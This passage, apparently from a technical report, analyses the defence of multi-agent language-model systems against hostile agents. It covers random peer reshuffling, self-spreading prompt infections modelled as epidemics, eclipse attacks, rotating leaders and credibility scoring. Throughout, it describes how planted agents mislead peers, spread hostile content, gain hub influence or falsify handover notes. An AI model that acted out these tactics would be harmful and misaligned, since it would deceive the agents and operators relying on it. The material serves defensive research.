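The influence penalty takes effect slowly against such an agent. If its recipients accept everything it writes, its influence is 0.5 after the first round, so each connection to an unsure opponent still adds more to the score (0.4) than the penalty subtracts ($0.7\times0.5=0.35$). The penalty exceeds this gain only after the recipients accept everything for a second round, which raises the agent's influence to 0.75. A hostile agent can also accept every criticism it receives without changing its answer, which raises the influence of its honest critics and may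 leave them with fewer readers. A blind draw doesn't depend on claims or past success, so a hostile agent can't use either to gain readers.

PEAR might still withstand a lying agent, since honest agents can reject bad criticism. Neither the PEAR experiments nor the main experiments in Liverpool included a planted attacker.

### Changing connections under attack

In the main tests of *TodyComm*, six agents discuss a question for four rounds, and some of them turn hostile in round three or four and argue for a specific wrong answer. The system gives each agent a score between 0 and 1 based on its behavior so far, excludes agents with low scores, and connects the pairs whose scores have the largest product. It learns to set these scores by training on questions with known answers.

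The following averages are calculated from its results on five sets of questions.

| Method | 2 of 6 hostile | 3 of 6 hostile | 4 of 6 hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed random connections | 68.9% | 55.4% | 50.7% |
| Everyone connected | 70.9% | 55.2% | 50.2% |
| AgentPrune (connections learned, then fixed) | 77.0% | 60.5% | 55.8% |
| TodyComm (connections change every round) | 79.0% | 77.4% | 73.4% |

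TodyComm's lead is small when a third of the agents are hostile, and on medical questions it trailed two other methods by about six points. Its lead becomes large once at least half are hostile, but part of that probably comes from how the group decides, not from the changing connections. The other methods in the table let all six agents contribute to the final answer, while TodyComm can exclude agents that appear untrustworthy. If four of six agents vote for the same wrong answer, an ordinary majority vote will be wrong however the discussion is arranged.

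Fewer connections sometimes helped too. With four hostile agents, limiting each agent to one sender and one reader raised accuracy on general-knowledge questions from 64.7% to 70.6%.

The experiments in the table don't test blind reshuffling, because their random connections stay the same throughout. *TopoDIM* (2026) doesn't test it either. In its small test on programming problems, where one randomly chosen agent was hostile, a debate with fixed connections lost 1.2 points, three methods labeled dynamic lost 0.43 on average, and its own method lost 0.3. These differences are small, and according to *TodyComm*, at least two of the three "dynamic" methods learn their connections in advance and keep them while the agents work. No published experiment seems to compare blind reshuffling with a fixed layout when one of the agents is hostile, so the effect has to be calculated.

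### How many agents read the attacker

Suppose one of the eight agents in the Liverpool setup is hostile. An honest agent draws two of its seven peers, and 15 of the 21 possible pairs don't include the attacker. The chance that it still hasn't read the attacker directly after $r$ updates is therefore

$$\left(\tfrac57\right)^r.$$

If a ring of eight agents with one attacker is randomly reshuffled before each update, the chance that a given honest agent has never read the attacker's messages is 51% after two updates and about 1% after 13, the number in a full 14-round discussion. In a fixed ring, the attacker's two neighbors read its messages at every update, and the other five honest agents never do.

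With either the ring or reshuffling, an average of two agents read the attacker each round, which makes 26 readings over 13 updates. In the ring, the same two agents read it 13 times each, while reshuffling spreads the readings over seven agents, at an average of 3.7 each. Which rule is worse depends on how many readings it takes to mislead an honest agent.

| Readings needed | Agents misled, ring | Agents misled, random peers |
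|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 2 | 5.4 |
| 5 | 2 | 2.1 |
| 7 | 2 | 0.3 |

These averages cover a full discussion and assume that misled agents don't mislead others. Reshuffling protects almost everyone if the attacker needs repeated messages to mislead an agent. If a single message is enough, reshuffling spreads the harm from the attacker's neighbors to the wider group. Stopping at round 3 would then reduce the average number of misled agents from 6.9 to 3.4, although the ring would still do better with two.

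Messages also travel indirectly, since an honest agent may repeat what it has read. After two updates, 74% of honest agents have had direct or indirect contact with the attacker under the random rule, compared with 57% in the ring. The ring catches up after four updates. If opinions shift gradually, as in the model Abedini and colleagues use, the attacker's average share of the final opinion is almost the same, at 22% in the ring and 23% with random peers ($\psi=0.5$).

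With random peers, the number of agents who read the attacker varies by chance from round to round. In any one round, there is a 9% chance that nobody does and an 11% chance that at least four of the seven honest agents do. If four or more read it just before the final vote, the group has little time to recover. A program can avoid this by keeping the ring and randomly reassigning the agents' places in it every round. The attacker then always has exactly two readers, but never knows which agents they will be.

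Having agents swap places also makes reshuffling compatible with Lee and colleagues' method for filtering out neighbors' worst answers. That method requires a well-connected topology, and swapping places keeps the topology well connected. Drawing peers independently does not guarantee this. Neither way of reshuffling can limit the number of hostile neighbors if there are more hostile agents than the filter allows for.

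### Messages that turn readers into senders

The case for reshuffling changes if a hostile message makes its reader pass it on. Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of attack in *Agent Smith*, using groups of agents that process both text and images. Once the hostile content enters one agent's memory, that agent shares it with the next, and the attacker doesn't have to do anything further.

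Each round, the simulation randomly divides the agents into questioners and answerers and pairs each questioner with one answerer. Infection passes only from questioner to answerer, with probability $\beta$. An infected agent recovers with probability $\gamma$ per round, for instance because newer material pushes the hostile content out of its memory.

Let $c$ be the share of agents that are infected. A pair can produce a new infection only if the questioner is infected and the answerer is healthy, which happens with probability $c(1-c)$. There are half as many pairs as agents, so new infections add $\beta c(1-c)/2$ to the infected share in each round, and recovery removes $\gamma c$:

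$$\frac{dc}{dt}=\frac{\beta c(1-c)}{2}-\gamma c.$$

While $c$ is small, the infected share grows at a rate of about $\beta/2-\gamma$. The infection therefore spreads if $\beta>2\gamma$ and dies out otherwise. The factor of two appears because an agent asks questions, and can infect others, in only half of the rounds. A spreading infection eventually settles at a share of

$$1-\frac{2\gamma}{\beta}.$$

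If every contact passes on the infection ($\beta=1$) and a tenth of infected agents recover per round, 80% of the group ends up infected. If half recover per round, the infection disappears.

The infection grows exponentially at first, so making the group much larger adds little protection. With $\beta=1$ and no recovery, infecting a billion agents takes only about 14 more rounds than infecting a million.

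Gu and colleagues started one set of simulations with one of 256 agents infected. The table compares the share of agents that behaved harmfully with the share that the formula predicts for $\beta=1$ and $\gamma=0$.

| Round | Simulation | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14% | 18% |
| 16 | 91% | 92% |
| 24 | 99% | 99.8% |

More varied conversations slowed the spread of the hostile content only slightly. In a simulation of a million agents, nearly all were infected before round 32. To save computing time, that run began with the hostile content in 1,024 agents instead of one.

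Shorter memories weakened the attack. In the more varied conversations, 44% to 56% of agents were behaving harmfully at round 16 when they kept only their two most recent images, compared with 78% to 90% when they kept ten. Some weaker versions of the attack spread widely but failed because most carriers didn't produce the exact harmful output the researchers were looking for.

The main simulations used LLaVA-1.5, a small model from 2023, and agents that only chatted in random pairs. Newer models may be harder to infect, but the formula still applies to them with a lower $\beta$.

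### Fast and slow exchange of partners

Random pairing helps an infection spread because each infected agent keeps meeting healthy ones. In a fixed ring, an infected agent's neighbors soon catch the infection, and after that its messages reach only infected agents. Suppose every agent reads two others per round and reading an infected agent always infects the reader. In a ring of 1,000 agents, the infection advances by one agent in each direction per round and takes 500 rounds to reach everyone. With random peers, the number of infected agents nearly triples in each early round, and about 99.9% are infected after eight rounds. The topology matters much less in a small group. With eight agents, the infection takes four rounds to reach everyone in a ring and about as long with random peers.

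The same speed also helps honest information spread. *Revisiting Gossip Protocols* (2025) proposes that agents regularly exchange news with random peers, because the news then reaches the whole group quickly without any central agent. A defender could send a warning this way, though the infection would already have begun to spread.

Epidemiologists call changing contacts "partner exchange" and study its effects. Two groups whose members have the same number of contacts at any moment can have very different epidemics if one group changes partners often and the other rarely. Suppose each agent has one partner at a time, and an infected agent has a 50% chance per round of infecting a healthy partner and recovers after ten rounds.

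| Rounds with each partner | Partners in ten rounds | Average number of agents infected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 5 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 1 | Just under 1 |

An infection can grow only if each infected agent infects more than one other on average. It grows very quickly when agents change partners every round, but can't grow when they keep the same partner for all ten rounds. The calculation overstates the danger of long partnerships, because a newly infected agent spends the rest of its current partnership with the agent that infected it.

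Slow reshuffling is therefore safer against spreading attacks, while fast reshuffling gives an outside attacker less time to use what it knows about the connections. Long partnerships also let agents return favors, which can help or harm the group. One compromise is to reshuffle often within small teams and rarely between them. An infection would quickly take over its own team but have few chances to reach the others.

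### Keeping an infection below the threshold

A defender can lower $\beta$ by screening messages or raise $\gamma$ by cleaning agents, and the threshold gives the amount needed. If every contact in the paired chats passes on the infection, the group has to clean half of its agents each round. If a filter blocks 80% of infections, cleaning a tenth is enough.

A group needs stricter measures if each agent reads two random peers per round. An infected agent then has two readers per round on average, whereas in the paired chats it sends to one agent every other round. The infection's early growth rate is roughly $2\beta-\gamma$, so it spreads if $\beta>\gamma/2$. With the same filter, the group would have to clean at least 40% of its agents per round instead of 10%. A team that switches from paired chats to reading several random peers should recalculate how often it needs to clean its agents.

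Gu and colleagues left open how to design a practical defense. *Cowpox* (2025) uses their model and counters the infection with a competing one. Special agents look for suspicious items in memory and replace them with harmless "cure" samples. Other agents then tend to retrieve the cure instead of the hostile content and pass it on, and random contact helps it spread as fast as the attack did.

*Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026) objects that such cures make the agents' answers more alike and suppress the symptoms without restoring infected agents. Less varied answers are a serious drawback in a group whose members are supposed to correct one another.

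Ordinary persuasion can also spread through a group. In the tests in *BlindGuard*, attackers gave some agents misleading instructions, and the group then talked for three rounds over randomly chosen connections. Without a defense, the attack success rate rose from 41% after the first round to 63% after the second and 75% after the third. G-Safeguard, a detector trained on labeled examples of attacks, kept the rate between 19% and 21% in all three rounds.

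*INFA-Guard* (2026) also targets the spread of infection between agents, and measures defenses on random topologies after three rounds. Its measures include the share of agents that misbehave and whether the majority still gets the right answer. The difference matters when a group votes, because an infection may change no decisions at 40% of the agents but can change all of them at 60%.

### Surrounding one victim

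Random connections have a clear advantage over fixed ones against an attacker who wants to mislead one particular agent. In a fixed ring, the attacker can compromise the victim's two neighbors, and from then on the victim reads only hostile messages. If the victim instead draws two of its seven peers at random each round, it draws both compromised agents once in 21 rounds on average. The chance of this happening at least once in 13 updates is 47%, but the victim usually hears from at least one honest agent in the next round.

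Computer scientists call this an eclipse attack when it happens in a peer-to-peer network, where computers communicate directly without a central server. *AUPE* (2026) gives the example of Bitcoin, where hostile computers could take over all of a victim's connections and cut it off from honest computers. The victim would then see only what the attacker chose to show it.

In a large network, no computer has a complete list of members to draw peers from. *Hopper* (2026) describes how peer-sampling protocols solve this. Each computer keeps a small set of addresses, called its view, and chooses its contacts from it. It constantly refreshes the view by receiving addresses that other computers send (push) and by asking them for theirs (pull).

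Hostile members can distort both streams by sending out one another's addresses as often as they can and answering requests with only hostile addresses. If 20% of the members are hostile but each of their addresses appears ten times as often as each honest one, a computer that picks at random from the addresses it receives will choose a hostile peer 71% of the time.

Brahms, a 2008 protocol that Hopper builds on, counters this by making repetition useless. Each computer assigns every address a random but fixed rank and keeps the address with the lowest rank it has seen. Receiving an address a thousand times doesn't change its rank, so in the example the chance of keeping a hostile address falls back to 20% once the computer has seen all the addresses. The computer repeats the procedure with different ranks to get more peers. An attacker can still gain an advantage by registering many false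 identities or preventing honest addresses from arriving.

Later protocols try to remove more of the bias. *AUPE* reports that one of them, BASALT, resists attacks better than Brahms but becomes less effective when more than 20% of the members are hostile. Attackers can also behave well at first. In one test in *Hopper*, hostile members follow the rules for 10,000 rounds before they attack. A defense that gives equal weight to everything it has seen will be slow to react to the change, so Hopper limits its memory and concentrates on recent addresses.

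An attacker also reaches fewer agents when it can't choose who receives its messages. In *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (2025), computers train a model together, and each honest computer pulls updates from a few random peers instead of accepting whatever others send. A hostile computer therefore can't send its updates to everyone in every round. The Liverpool rule has the same advantage. If the eight agents could choose their readers, the attacker would write to all seven others each time, but under the random rule it reaches two on average.

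A company running its own agents has a complete list of them, so it doesn't need a peer-sampling protocol. Ordinary software can draw each agent's peers from the list and deliver messages only between those peers. The agents must not have another way to contact one another, such as a shared folder or message board, because a hostile agent could use it to reach the whole group in every round.

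## What random and rotating assignment costs in coordination

A group that picks its leader at random often doesn't get the best one. Changing leaders also interrupts the work, makes it harder for agents to learn whom to trust, and makes each run different from the last. Groups can reduce all of these problems, but they usually give up some protection to do so.

### When the best coordinator is worth the risk

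Suppose five agents would succeed as coordinator with probabilities 0.90, 0.80, 0.75, 0.70 and 0.65. An attacker targets a share $x$ of the tasks. In each of those, it compromises one agent before the draw, and the task fails if that agent becomes coordinator. A group that always uses its best agent succeeds with probability

$$0.90(1-x).$$

An even draw succeeds 76% of the time without an attack. The attacker does the most damage by aiming at the best agent, which gets the job in one draw out of five, so an attack lowers the success rate by $0.90/5=0.18$. With the draw, the group succeeds with probability

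$$0.76-0.18x.$$

The two are equal at $x=0.14/0.72\approx0.19$, so the draw is worthwhile only if the attacker targets more than about 19% of tasks. The group can also draw from its best two or three agents.

| Tasks attacked | Always the best | Best two | Best three | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 85% | 82% | 76% |
| 10% | 81% | 80.5% | 79% | 74% |
| 20% | 72% | 76% | 76% | 72% |
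| 30% | 63% | 71.5% | 73% | 71% |
| 50% | 45% | 62.5% | 67% | 67% |

Drawing the coordinator from the best two agents works best when the attacker targets between 11% and 22% of tasks, and drawing from the best three works best from there up to 39%. Drawing from all the agents works best only above 61%. At the break-even point, where the attacker targets 19% of tasks, a permanent coordinator and a draw from all the agents both succeed 72.5% of the time, while a draw from the best two succeeds 76%.

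But a smaller pool is easier to attack. An attacker who can compromise two agents is certain to control the coordinator if the group draws from only the best two, but has a 40% chance if the group draws from all five.

If the best of $n$ agents succeeds with probability $a$ and the average agent with probability $m$, the full draw breaks even with the permanent coordinator at

$$x^*=\frac{a-m}{a(1-1/n)}.$$

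For equally good copies of one model, $a=m$ and the draw costs nothing. Different models can be much further apart than the five agents above. In Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, teams with three hostile agents out of five answered 75.5% of grade-school math questions correctly when they ran on Qwen2.5, 47.5% on Llama 3.2 and 12% on Mistral. If three coordinators differed by that much, an even draw would pay off only if the attacker targeted more than 61% of tasks. (These are scores of whole teams under attack, so they give only a rough idea of how much coordinators might differ.)

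The comparison also assumes that nobody has planted a hostile agent. If the weakest of the five is hostile and ruins every task it coordinates, the even draw succeeds 63% of the time, while a group that always uses its best agent still succeeds 90%. Choosing by ability doesn't protect the group if the planted agent is the best performer.

A group can sometimes choose among finished answers instead of choosing a coordinator in advance. *DeliberationBench* (Kaushal and Singh, 2026) compared three deliberation methods with selecting the best response from a pool of model outputs. Over 270 questions, each run three times, the selected response had a win rate of 82.5%, compared with 13.8% for the best deliberation method, even though deliberation cost more to run. The comparison didn't involve leaders or attackers, but it suggests a cheaper way to use a lottery, in which every agent writes an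 answer and a randomly drawn judge selects one. A weak agent would then do less harm than as coordinator, provided the judge can recognize a good answer.

### Handing over the work

A new leader needs a record of what the group has discussed and decided, what each agent is doing, and what the group's tools have returned. A language model works only from the text it receives in each call, so a successor can in principle get exactly what its predecessor had. The extra work is in processing that text again. The software that runs a permanent leader can usually store the results of processing earlier text and process only the new messages, but a leader with a different model or different instructions may have to start from the beginning.

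Suppose each round of a ten-round task adds 3,000 tokens to the record, and the leader needs the whole record before each round.

| Length of term | Handovers | Tokens that leaders process |
|---|---|---|
| Ten rounds | 0 | 27,000 |
| Five rounds | 1 | 39,000 |
| Two rounds | 4 | 75,000 |
| One round | 9 | 135,000 |

These figures are calculated, and they overstate the extra processing for some groups. If every agent reads every message, the next leader has already processed the record. In a star network, only the hub has seen everything, so a new hub still has to read the record. Agents that run on the same model can also reuse each other's processing of the record if the software puts the record first and each agent's instructions last.

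A summary reduces the reading but can leave things out. In Ebrahimi and colleagues' system, a judge reads the log of the agents' messages. When the log became too long for the judge, a program compressed it, sometimes more than once. This took extra time, and the researchers warn that repeated compression can remove details the judge needs.

The errors build up if each leader summarizes its predecessor's summary. If an important fact has a 95% chance of surviving each summary, it has only a 63% chance of surviving nine handovers. Leaders that can go back to the full record avoid this. A separate record also limits what a hostile leader can do at handover. If the leader writes the only handover note, it can leave out an objection or report a decision that nobody made, and its successor has no way to check.

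A hostile message in the shared record reaches every later leader. Restarting the incoming leader from a clean state normally removes an earlier compromise, but it doesn't help if the leader then reads the same message again, so the group would also have to screen the record.

Longer terms mean fewer handovers, but they also give an adaptive attacker more time in control. Suppose a handover takes time $c$, compromising a new leader takes a longer time $d$, and the attacker goes after a share $q$ of the leaders as soon as they take office. With terms of length $L\ge d$, the group loses this share of its time:

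$$\frac{c}{L}+q\left(1-\frac{d}{L}\right).$$

If $q$ is greater than $c/d$, the best term is $d$, which is just short enough to keep the attacker out. If $q$ is smaller, longer terms are always better. With a two-minute handover ($c$) and a 20-minute attack ($d$), the threshold is 10%. When the attacker targets 30% of leaders, the group loses 10% of its time with 20-minute terms and 23% with one-hour terms. When it targets only 5%, the group still loses 10% with 20-minute terms, but just under 7% with one-hour terms.

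Overlapping terms can shorten the interruption. The next leader follows the group's work during the last part of the current term, so it is ready when it takes over. But an attacker who learns which agent is next can start early, and if the overlap lasts as long as the attack takes, the successor is compromised before its term begins. The group could instead have two candidates follow the work and pick one at random at the handover. An attacker who can compromise only one of them then has a 50% chance of getting the leader, but one more agent has to follow the work.

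### Cooperation when partners keep changing

Rotation can also weaken cooperation, because agents that won't meet again have less reason to treat each other well. *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans* (Rand, Arbesman and Christakis, 2011) tested how changing partners affects people, using nearly 800 volunteers (Harvard, 2011). *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* (Jordan, Rand and colleagues, 2013) describes the rules. The groups averaged 20 people, and each possible pair had a 20% chance of being connected at the start. In every round, a player could cooperate, giving up 50 points per neighbor so that each neighbor received 100, or defect and give up nothing. After each round, the game had an 80% chance of continuing.

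| How neighbors changed | Cooperation over time |
|---|---|
| Not at all | Fell |
| Random reshuffling every round | Fell |
| By choice, for 10% of pairs per round | Fell |
| By choice, for 30% of pairs per round | Stayed high |

When a pair's connection came up for a possible change, one of the two players learned what the other had just done and could form or break the connection. With enough chances to do this, players dropped defectors and connected with cooperators, so cooperating benefited players. Fixed neighbors alone didn't sustain cooperation. One reason may be that players had to make the same choice toward all their neighbors, so they couldn't punish a defector without also hurting cooperators.

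In a game with only two players, this problem disappears, and keeping the same partner helps much more. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, cite an earlier experiment in which people played 100 rounds of such a game. They cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% of the time with changing partners. Gao and Raffo ran a similar game with five small open models. These are the results for people and three of the models:

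| Player | Same partner | Changing partners |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56.1% | 28.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 7B | 93% | 88% |
| Phi Mini MoE | 28% | 50% |

None of the five models showed a drop comparable to the one in humans. However, with changing partners, the model also played against an agent without a memory and received no history of its opponent's choices, so the two conditions differed in more than the partner.

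An older study, *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents* (Han, Battu and colleagues, 2024), found a similar difference from people. GPT-4 cooperated more with randomly mixed partners than with fixed neighbors in a ring.

Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI*, let eight agents choose their own partners in a game much like the one Rand and colleagues used. In groups of four different models, Mistral cooperated at least 94% of the time and Phi3 at most 37%. Cooperation averaged 65% with neutral instructions and 93% with instructions to maximize the wealth of the whole society. They didn't compare this setup with fixed or randomly reshuffled partners, so the experiment doesn't show whether choosing partners helped.

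Reshuffling may therefore reduce cooperation less among language models than among people. The evidence comes from simple games and mostly from small or old models, so a team would need to test this with its own agents.

Telling agents about the reshuffling could affect coordination as much as the reshuffling itself. El Mir and colleagues used a game that gives the highest payoff only if all four players cooperate. Agents in a ring cooperated in 35% of their choices when their instructions explained that they could see only their neighbors' messages, and in all of their choices when the same restriction applied without the explanation. In a star, the explanation lowered cooperation from 88% to 24%. The instructions without the explanation also left out the number of players. El Mir and colleagues suspect that the explanation made agents worry about players they couldn't see.

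A designer could avoid this loss by not telling agents that their view is limited, but some suspicion is useful when a neighbor is lying, and an agent that doesn't know it is missing other agents' messages has less reason to question what its neighbors tell it. In the same game, when everyone could see every message, honest players' cooperation fell from 98% in the first round to 43% in the second after one player broke its promise.

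Letting agents choose their partners, as in the human experiment, also creates a security risk, because a planted agent can gain the influence of a hub by cooperating until many others have connected to it. A safer arrangement lets agents reject partners they have had bad experiences with, assigns partners at random from the rest, and limits how many readers any agent can have. Colluding agents could still isolate honest ones by rejecting them, so the group may need to limit rejections as well.

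### Scores that stay with the agent

Agents can avoid a bad partner only if they know how it behaved before. Gallo, Riyanto and colleagues (2022) found in *Cooperation and Punishment Mechanisms in Uncertain and Dynamic Social Networks* that uncertainty about reputations significantly reduced cooperation among people, while how quickly partners could change had only a secondary effect. A group that rotates its members may therefore lose little cooperation if it keeps reliable records of each member's behavior.

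Records don't always help, though. In *Reputation Effects in Social Networks Do Not Promote Cooperation* (Corten, Rosenkranz and colleagues, 2016), 156 people played two-person games in groups of six. Some saw only the outcomes of their own games, and others saw the outcomes of everyone's. The extra information did not increase cooperation.

Ebrahimi and colleagues built a record of this kind for language-model agents. Each agent has a credibility score, which starts at a default value such as 0.5. In one version, the system works like this:

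1. For each question, a program randomly draws six of the ten possible connections among five agents.
2. The agents answer, read their neighbors' messages and revise their answers.
3. A trusted coordinator combines the answers and takes the credibility scores into account.
4. A separate judge rates the final answer and estimates how much each agent contributed to it.
5. The program updates the scores.

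If agent $i$ has the score $C_i$ and contributed a share $s_i$ to an answer with the rating $r$, which runs from $-1$ to 1, its new score is

$$C_i^{\text{new}}=C_i(1+\eta s_i r),$$

where $\eta$ sets how fast scores change. With $\eta=0.2$, an agent that contributes half of a completely wrong answer loses 10% of its score. After ten such answers, it has fallen from 0.5 to 0.17, while an agent that contributed a tenth of each is still at 0.41. An honest agent can also lose credibility this way if hostile agents dominate the result.

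When three of the five agents were hostile, the scores improved accuracy in almost every combination of model and task that Ebrahimi and colleagues report. The Qwen team's accuracy on grade-school math rose from 65% to 75.5%. A simple majority vote did even better on those questions, possibly because the judge misjudged contributions to long calculations. The method depends heavily on the judge. When Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini as the judge with the much weaker Llama 3.2, they report that the Qwen team's accuracy fell by 54%.

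The random connections didn't disrupt the scoring, because each score is attached to an agent, not a position. If B gave bad answers when four agents were reading them, its low score still applies when only one agent is reading them or when B becomes the judge. Roles and neighbors can change often, as long as the program can still identify each agent.

Hiding identities from the program would make the scores useless, because it couldn't match agents from one round to the next and every agent would start again at 0.5. Anonymous votes cause the same problem, because nobody can tell which agent cast a bad one. Letting agents rejoin under new names also causes it, since any agent with a score below 0.5 would gain by rejoining.

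The group can hide identities from the agents but not from the scoring program, for example by giving every agent a new name for each task. The agents then can't recognize one another and return favors the way the fixed pairs did in Abbink's bribery experiment. They also can't choose their own partners, so the program has to choose for them. Ebrahimi and colleagues already hide the contribution estimates from the agents so that the estimates are harder to game.

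The scoring program then becomes a central target. An attacker who can read the scores knows which agents have the most influence, and an attacker who can change them can give a hostile agent the highest score. Abedini and colleagues' test with frozen scores showed that the group also has to keep checking agents with high scores.

### Finding out what went wrong

When an answer is wrong, an operator often wants to rerun the task to see where the mistake began. If the software draws a new hub and judge for the second run, the mistake may disappear without explanation. Six agents can fill these two roles in 30 ways, so ten rounds with a new draw each time have about 590 trillion possible sequences of assignments.

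Decisions made by groups of language models can be hard to reproduce even with fixed roles. In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) had committees of five agents discuss policy questions for 20 rounds. They ran one set of committees on their own hardware, under conditions controlled tightly enough that exact repeats gave identical results. Even then, when they reworded the question slightly without changing its meaning, the discussions drifted apart and often ended in different decisions.

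The researchers also ran committees through commercial services with the temperature set to zero, and even runs with identical instructions diverged. For each pair of runs, they measured the distance between the committees' average preferences, then estimated how fast the mean distance grew. The last column is calculated from their growth rates for one health-policy question.

| Committee | Growth rate per round | Growth from round 3 to round 20 |
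|---|---|---|
| One model, no roles | 0.0221 | 1.5 times |
| One model, assigned roles | 0.0541 | 2.5 times |
| Different models, assigned roles | 0.0519 | 2.4 times |
| Different models, no roles | 0.0947 | 5.0 times |

Shimao and colleagues found that giving agents roles increased divergence when they all ran on the same model but reduced it when they ran on different models. In the single-model committee with roles, removing the chair, which pulls the discussion together, reduced divergence more than removing any other role. The study didn't assign roles at random, but if the chair has this much effect, drawing a different model as chair for each run would probably make the results vary more.

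The committees became more stable when agents saw only the last three arguments instead of the last 15, with divergence falling in all four scenarios tested. A group could shorten its agents' memories to make its runs more consistent, but a new leader would then know less about the earlier discussion.

Logs can make an individual run traceable. In *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026) replayed committee discussions on their own hardware with a model that always chose the most likely next token. They saved the prompts, every token, the model's leading alternatives, the agents' stated preferences and a hash of the transcript. They continued 16 of the replays to the end without changing anything, and all 16 matched the originals exactly.

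They then disturbed the model's internal calculations at single points where two tokens were almost equally likely. In 15 cases where this changed the text, they let the committee continue, and three ended in a different final decision. They selected these cases deliberately, so the share doesn't measure how often this happens in normal use. Still, if a failed task succeeds with a different judge, an operator can't conclude that the first judge was at fault, because the result might also have changed with the same judge.

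For a group that assigns roles at random, the log must also record the seed, the round number, the numbered list of eligible agents and the resulting assignment. The draw depends on the list, so if a seventh agent joins a group of six, the formula $H(s\,\|\,r)\bmod n$ gives a different result in about six rounds out of seven. With a commercial model that can't repeat its output exactly, the operator has to save the messages and replay them.

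With such a log, random assignment can make some faults easier to trace than a fixed layout does. If B is always the judge and 40% of tasks fail, the cause could be B or the difficulty of the tasks. If a group of six agents instead draws its judge at random for 300 tasks, each agent judges about 50. Suppose tasks fail 40% of the time under B and 10% under the others. That difference is more than four times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. This works only for repeated faults, because an agent that misbehaves once leaves too little data.

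Random assignment can also distort comparisons between two versions of a system. If a tester draws one of the five coordinators from the beginning of this section and uses it for a whole test, the same system could have a success rate of 90% or 65%, depending on the draw. Drawing a new coordinator for every question avoids this, and using the same sequence of draws for both versions makes the comparison fairer.

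The log also reduces the secrecy that the lottery provides. A logged seed could reveal later draws, so the operator can use a new seed for each task and log it only after the task ends. Even then, a log of who judged what remains sensitive, because a worker that has made a deal with a judge could use it to check whether the judge kept the deal.
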